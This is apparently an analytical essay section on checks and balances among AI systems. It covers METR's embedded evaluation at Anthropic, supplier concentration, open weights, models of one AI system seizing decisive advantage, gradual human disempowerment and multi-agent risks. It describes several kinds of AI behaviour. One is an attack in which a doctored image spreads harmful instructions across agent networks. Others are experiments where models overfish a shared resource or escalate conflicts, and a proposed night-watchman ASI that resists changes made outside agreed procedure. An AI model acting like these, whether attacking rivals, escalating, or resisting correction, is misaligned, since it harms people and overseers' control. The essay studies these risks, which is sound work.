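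METR has fewer of the other things a counter-power needs. The study of research speed took over eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it used mostly to analyse data. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but a team that works in the company's offices and on its equipment inevitably depends on it to some extent.

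The critic SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's oversight of Anthropic is worse than inadequate because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

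Gyges wrote this in September, a month before Anthropic gave up its veto, but the point about authority still holds. Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot send its examiners away, because they are there by law. METR has no power to stop a model's release. It can criticise Anthropic or leave in protest, but if it left, it would lose its best source of information.

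Evaluators with access and authority also need good methods. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. She also pointed out that the software around a model affects what an agent can do, so a weaker model with better software may outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests only the model could miss this.

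Legislation could fill some of the gaps. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a public body paid the evaluators and the law guaranteed their access, a company could no longer end an evaluation it disliked. Someone outside the company could also read disputed redactions in confidence and rule on them.

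### A parliament and a supplier

The redactions led to a dispute between Anthropic and a committee of the British House of Commons. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on November 27, 2026, to ask for the full report on research speed. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

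Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne's argument is strong because Anthropic's stated reason concerns rival developers, not parliamentary committees. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, but a secure reading room would reduce that risk. METR's staff have seen the evidence and the committee has not, even though the committee has a democratic mandate that METR lacks. Commons committees can formally demand papers, but they have few practical ways to force an American company to hand over documents it holds abroad.

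A state can also lose some of its independence when the same people work for it and for companies. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She also asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident.

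The MP who received Elmore's answer had asked about a proposal to let the US government temporarily halt AI development on safety grounds. Such a power would let a state block development, which voluntary testing does not. But a government could use stronger powers to make a company drop safeguards as well as add them.

Suppose a government wants to use a vendor's model to watch all its citizens, and the vendor refuses. The refusal only delays the surveillance unless no other vendor can do the work. In that case it protects the citizens, but a private company is now deciding what an elected government may do, and it might later refuse something the voters want. Courts and legislators can limit both sides by publicly setting rules for what the state may ask and what a vendor may decline. Without such rules, the outcome depends on which of the two needs the other more.

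### Concentration and the cost of leaving

A customer has less power to refuse a supplier if it has no alternative. Economists measure market concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' shares. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

Suppose the housing ministry divides its work equally among advisers from five vendors. By this measure it has five suppliers. If three of the vendors rent computers from one cloud company and two from another, the cloud companies' shares are 60% and 40%, and the ministry has 1 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 1.9 suppliers at that level. If both cloud companies buy all their chips from one manufacturer, the ministry has one chip supplier. A company at any of these levels could cut off or restrict every adviser that depends on it, so a count of vendors can make a ministry look much safer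 than it is.

The real supply chain also narrows to a few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the commercial machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Neither company advises the ministry, so neither can directly slant the advice it receives. But a government that controlled their exports could influence who can run advanced AI.

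Even a customer with several possible suppliers may find it expensive to leave its current one. Suppose changing vendors would cost the ministry £3 million in retesting, new software and training, and its building programme has two years left. It will stay unless its current vendor's bad advice costs it more than £1.5 million a year. If it could cut the switching cost to £500,000, it would leave once the loss passed £250,000 a year. The theorem on competing advisers assumes that the user can pick whichever provider is best for her, so high switching costs weaken the protection that competition gives.

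Before any dispute begins, the ministry can make it easier to switch vendors. It can require vendors to store its records in a common format, and it can keep a second vendor working on a small part of the programme. It can also run the whole office on the second vendor's system for a week each year to find out what breaks.

Common standards for how agents communicate also help, because they let a customer replace one agent without rebuilding everything around it. But Tomašev and colleagues note that these standards make it easier for agents to find and hire each other, which is how a patchwork AGI could form. They warn that if connecting agents becomes almost free, the network might grow faster than the safety measures around it. That could make the agents as a whole harder to oversee.

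### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone with enough computers run and change it. The ministry could keep such a model as a reserve, and the developer couldn't withdraw that copy, raise its price or secretly alter it after the ministry had tested it. Outside researchers could also run probes on it to detect collusion without the vendor's help.

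The reserve has to be good enough to use. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A model six months behind is a realistic alternative for a ministry that forecasts housing demand. But if the leading developers all improve at the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, a six-month gap now represents as much progress as a year did before late 2025.

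A model with open weights can still be untrustworthy, because any bias the developer trained into it is in every copy, and nobody can find it just by reading the weights. A ministry also needs computers powerful enough to run the model. If it rents them from the cloud company that its main vendor uses, that company can cut off both models.

The main objection to open weights is misuse. Anyone can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A criminal who wanted help breaking into a city's flood controls could keep using the model long after everyone knew it was dangerous.

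Supporters of open models reply that closed models do not remove this danger, since people can steal or trick them. They also argue that keeping the most capable AI in a few companies lets their owners misuse it. They add that if open models are some months behind, defenders can use the stronger closed models first to find and repair weaknesses.

This reply works best where repairs are fast. A software company can send out a fix in days, but a city may take years to replace the old computers that run its floodgates, so a few months' warning would not be enough. The case for publishing weights therefore depends on what the model can do. It is much stronger for a model that writes good planning reports than for one that finds unknown flaws in industrial software.

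A developer could give the weights of its more dangerous models to a few public bodies without publishing them. The ministry could then keep running the version it had tested, and the labour department could examine a hiring model on its own computers. Each body would have to protect its copy from theft. Tenants who distrusted the ministry would still have no copy of their own.

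## How a balance among AI systems can collapse or leave people out

A second vendor or an outside auditor protects people only while it can keep up with the system it checks, and while institutions still have to take account of what people want. Either condition can fail without collusion. One AI system may outgrow the others until they cannot stop it. Or the systems may stay evenly matched but take over so much of the economy and government that people no longer influence either.

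### When one system improves faster

Suppose two AI systems start out equally capable, and one improves by 10% a month while the other improves by 5%. After two years, the first is about three times as capable as the second.

| Months | Faster system | Slower system | Ratio | Slower systems needed to outweigh the faster one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2 |
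| 24 | 9.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 36 | 30.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6 |

The last column assumes that capabilities add up, which overstates what the slower systems can do together. For example, four average chess players who confer will still lose to a grandmaster.

An AI system's percentage lead over another grows only if the leader improves at a faster rate. If both systems improved by 10% a month and one began three months earlier, it would stay 33% ahead. The leader might improve faster if AI systems do the research that improves them. Suppose a system of capability 1 improves at a rate of 5% a month, and the rate rises in proportion to capability. A system that starts at *x*₀ then reaches 1/(1/*x*₀ − 0.05*t*) after *t* months. If one system starts at 1.1 and the other at 1, the lead grows from 10% to 29% after a year, and after 18 months the first system is 11 times as capable. A few days later the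 formula gives it infinite capability, so something would have to slow the process before then, such as the time experiments take.

If every AI developer buys chips from the same few factories, limited supply could slow the leader, since no developer can add computing power faster than the factories can make chips. But a leader with more money can outbid its rivals, and its government can restrict chip exports to them.

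Rivals can also close the gap by copying the leader. They can steal its model's weights, download them if they are published, or train their own models on its answers. If copying always takes a month, no lead can last much longer than that. But copying also makes systems more alike. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) compares weight sharing among AI systems to gene swapping among bacteria. Such sharing could quickly make a varied population of systems uniform. Relying on copying to prevent dominance may therefore reduce the diversity that AI systems need to check each other.

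Weaker parties can also combine against the leader, and they have a strong reason to. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out that a developer that gets close to superintelligence threatens everyone else's power. It discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance. The threat works only if the others notice the project in time, and carrying it out could start a war.

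### Bostrom's case for a single dominant system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for expecting one system to dominate in *Superintelligence* (2014). If a system went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or weeks, it would probably complete the transition before any rival began it, because competing projects are rarely that close together. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to do so. Bostrom thought an AI system might be less restrained, because it could be free of the internal disagreements and risk aversion that hold governments back. If the transition took years, he thought several projects would probably advance together.

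Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, turn this into a model. The first system to become capable enough attacks all potential rivals as soon as it can, and the second tries to prepare a defence in time. The first becomes dominant if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system is behind. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare. A rival that is 15 days behind and needs three days to build a defence is ready on day 18, so it survives. If the rival is 60 days behind and an attack takes only six days, it has no chance. Unlike in Bostrom's argument, the time that the systems take to become capable makes no difference by itself, because it delays both equally.

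Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that a single winner is fairly likely. One reason is that attackers have an advantage in computer security when neither side has invested much. If a network has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of having fixed the flaw the attacker uses. A defender that finds 90 flaws has a 90% chance, so heavy investment can reverse the advantage.

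One AI system may not become dominant, because taking over the world may take much longer than breaking into a rival's computers. The leading system would still need chips, electricity and factories that others control, and governments could respond with ordinary weapons. The model leaves this out because it defines an attack as something that permanently disempowers any undefended rival. The main uncertainty is therefore how long such an attack would take. A three-month gap between leading developers would be reassuring if an attack took years, but not if it took a week.

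Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless think people would be safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single dominant system would give people a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would share human values, and people could join coalitions as small countries do. This assumes that the systems' values vary independently. If they were all trained in similar ways, there might be a 10% chance that all of them shared human values and a 90% chance that none did.

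Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that having many AI systems also creates a danger, because people could become casualties of wars between them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that people could survive a balance among superintelligent systems under human control only if there were a handful of them. If each system had a 1% chance a year of starting a catastrophe, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5% with five systems and about 63% with 100. The number of systems that best prevents domination may therefore be too high to prevent war.

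### Institutions that no longer need people

Even a lasting balance among AI systems would not guarantee that any of them served people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

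In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI systems did that work, less money would reach households, and companies could earn more by serving other automated companies than by serving people.

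Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and staff the police and army. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, one that gets most of its income from a source such as oil. Such a state can buy the loyalty of its elites and army, and has less reason to listen to everyone else.

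The comparison is suggestive, but oil does not always have this effect. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and kept them. Pensioners have plenty of political influence in many countries, although few of them work. Votes can therefore protect people whom the economy does not need, at least in states that still depend on other people's work.

On this account, culture changes in a similar way. Beliefs that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems could preserve and spread beliefs without human help, a harmful belief could last much longer.

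Competition could remove people from these institutions gradually. A building firm might go through the following steps:

1. An AI system recommends suppliers, and a manager decides.
2. A rival lets its AI system place orders directly, works faster and wins contracts. The first firm does the same.
3. Both firms stop training young buyers, because they expect AI to do the job soon.
4. The managers come to regret the change, but nobody at either firm can now do the work, and whichever firm slowed down first would lose business.

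People can be left out even if nobody wants that and the AI systems do exactly what their owners ask. They may also fail to notice the danger because their lives are improving. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for cases where people stay prosperous but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, perhaps because automated companies outbid them for land and energy. In one simplified projection, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would not show that people's position was secure.

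Institutions can restrain each other, as when a state regulates companies. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also work against people, since companies can use their wealth to weaken regulation. Even a successful remedy may shift the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty but makes them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. A serious difficulty for mutual checking among institutions is that all of them may be losing their need for people at the same time.

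The argument is weakest on how far the process would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises the assumption of uninterrupted AI progress. An interruption would give people time to notice the early steps while they could still reverse them. A recession, a major accident or a popular backlash might do the same. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

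### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, follows a similar process to human extinction. ("Multipolar" means that several powers exist and none dominates.) In the main story, it happens like this:

1. Software companies sell AI assistants for managers, who find that the software can direct their staff without them.
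2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so most industries adopt the software.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade mainly with each other. Together with robotic factories, they can produce almost anything without outside suppliers. Critch calls this network the production web.
4. One of these companies develops an AI engineer that improves the management software. Most of the companies then replace their remaining workers, with generous retirement packages.
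5. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators can no longer follow the money.
6. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so critics cannot show in court that the companies harm consumers.
7. People eventually agree that the companies are working against their long-term interests, but by then they depend on them and cannot shut them down. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

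In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate and keep up. Some governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, and the stricter countries relax theirs or decline. These versions all end the same way, because competition rewards faster production no matter who takes each step. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up.

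This is a problem for any check that works by catching an offender. An auditor could examine the production web and find that each company's software was doing its job. Removing one company would only leave a gap for another to fill. Critch therefore wants people to reduce competitive pressure and create more cooperative ways of doing business, as well as make each system safe.

The shareholders in the story need oxygen too, so AI systems that truly served them would not use it up unless the companies' owners failed to agree to stop together. They would need such an agreement because the owners of any single company gain little by holding back if the others carry on. People have sometimes managed agreements like this, and AI systems that served their owners well could help negotiate one. The story's ending therefore requires either that the systems do not really serve their owners or that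 bargaining fails for a very long time, even as the danger becomes obvious.

### Harm from rivalry itself

Rivalry can also do damage long before people lose control. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that aligning each AI agent with its owner does not prevent conflict if the owners want different things. Their example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later. This helps the user, but if everyone had such an assistant, nobody could get a table.

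Similar behaviour can exhaust a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a lake for fishing, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested avoided collapse in only 54% of cases. In another experiment, by Rivera and colleagues, AI agents controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models in the study escalated conflicts in some form, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but better models alone would not remove the incentive to take more than a fair share.

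Competition also rewards haste. If a government will sign with whichever vendor delivers first, a vendor that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose the contract to one that skips them. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate the longer-term effect with 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and catch nothing, while ten carry on and return full. Suppose the boats were AI agents, and the ratio of careless to careful agents grew by half each season because the careless ones attracted business faster. The careless share would rise from 10% to 56% in six seasons, without any agent changing its values.

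Bariach and Law conclude that people need to invest as seriously in the rules and incentives around agents as in aligning the agents themselves. Their fishing analogy depends on careless boats going unpunished, and a fine larger than the value of the catch would reverse the incentive. Critch also notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, which can happen when customers can tell which products are safe.

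Countries in an arms race act in haste and distrust each other. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build AI systems to detect attacks and promise to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that is not happening, which starts a war that kills everyone. In one version the retaliation is automatic. In another, people make the decision, but the result is the same because they see only the false report and have public instructions to retaliate. Having a person decide helps only if that person has another source of information and permission to wait.

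Faults can also spread through a network of agents that are not in conflict. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which might seem acceptable to someone who tested just one.

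Deliberate attacks can spread much faster. In a simulation by Gu and colleagues, one doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents during their ordinary exchanges. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if the number of infected agents doubled at each step, infecting a million would take 20 steps. The attack might also infect the agents that people were relying on to stop it.

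### Delegates, legal limits and defences

One way to preserve people's influence is to give each person an AI system that acts for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with automated institutions. Boulos (2025), head of policy at the AI company Imbue, argues that such agents could counterbalance technology platforms if the law supports them. A tenant's agent could check every charge from a landlord, compare it with other tenants' charges and organise a joint complaint.

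AI delegates would help people use the rights they have, but a landlord does not have to act on a tenant's complaint just because it is well written. The landlord may also be able to afford a much better delegate. If one company supplied both delegates, or designed the tenant's to favour the company's own services, the tenant might be no better off. Delegates therefore need votes, legal rights or bargaining power behind them, and must answer to the people they represent.

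Laws can limit what institutions delegate. Kulveit and colleagues mention mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. A California statute already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* supports "law-following AI", which developers would train to obey the law and not just its instructions. This could replace some of the protection lost when software replaces officials who might have refused an illegal order.

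These rules are weakest where delegation is most profitable. A company may have every decision signed by a person who approves out of habit. A country that enforces strict limits may also fall behind one that does not, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps without international agreement. Liability also works poorly against the production web, since a court needs a provable harm and a defendant who caused it.

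Better defences could reduce the danger from a runaway leader. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a quicker defence helps a rival that is only slightly behind. But if the rival is 60 days behind and an attack takes six days, cutting its defence time from three days to zero makes no difference. People would have to strengthen networks, power stations and weapons controls beforehand, so that an attack took more than 60 days. These defences would also limit the harm from wars and cascading faults, but they would do little about gradual disempowerment, in which nobody attacks.

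### An enforcer strong enough to dominate

Many of these remedies fail if one country or company can ignore them, so they may need a common enforcer, such as a treaty organisation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose an agreement to halt dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe AI. A halt would prevent a runaway lead and remove much of the reason to rush, but the members would need some way to stop a state that broke it.

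It is hard to decide how strong the enforcer should be. In the earlier example, the leading system has a capability of 9.8 after two years. Suppose it has three slower rivals at 3.2 each, or about 9.7 in total. An enforcer able to defeat all four together would need more than 19.5, which would make it a dominant system itself. An enforcer with a capability of 5 could still stop the leader if the three rivals helped, and the other four systems together could stop the enforcer if it abused its power. People who trust none of the systems are better off with this weaker enforcer, but it fails if the rivals don't help. A year later, the leader has 30.9 and the three rivals have about 17.4 in total, so the enforcer would need more than 13.5 even with their help.

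*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* accepts the dominance of one artificial superintelligence (ASI) in exchange for peace. It proposes that the leading powers jointly build the world's most capable AI system and limit it to a few duties, such as preventing invasions and large-scale biological attacks. The system would also block or audit any training run that might produce a rival, and would keep improving itself to stay ahead. The name comes from the night-watchman state, the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a government that does little more than protect people's rights.

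The proposal assumes that developers already know how to build a superintelligent system they can trust. The major powers would agree on its rules, verify its training and keep the right to amend its duties or retire it by consensus. But the system would resist any attempt to change it outside the agreed procedure. If it misread that procedure, or its makers made a mistake, nobody could force it to comply.

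Several variants of the proposal divide the power among AI systems. One system could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision was within the first system's authority, and a third could act. Alternatively, a Chinese night watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw the rest of the world. The proposal leaves open what would happen if the two disagreed, for example over an invasion of Taiwan. In these variants, the systems sharing power would again need to check each other, and they would be far more powerful than the systems they police.

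An enforcer limited to keeping the peace would not stop gradual disempowerment either. One commenter on the proposal suggests that peace might make the problem easier by reducing the pressure on states to compete economically. Peace would reduce the pressure that comes from fear of war, but companies would still compete for customers.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies a similar idea to the settlement of other star systems. Forethought, a research organisation, has not endorsed the proposal for Earth. If one colony attacked another galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so enforcement would have to be local. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman strong enough to overrule anyone in the new colony. It would enforce property rights and stop colonists from causing suffering on an enormous scale or,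 if physics allows it, destroying the universe. Otherwise the colony would govern itself.

Forethought acknowledges that bad rules might become permanent, that surveillance would probably have to be extensive, and that if every nightwatchman had the same design, a single flaw could affect every colony at once. Using different designs avoids that last problem but, as in any varied population of agents, makes it more likely that at least one is flawed, and a single rogue colony might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

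Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. It expects people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable limits of this kind, but says nobody should trust any government with such power today. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. An enforcer on Earth would have no such end date, because countries will always be within reach of one another.
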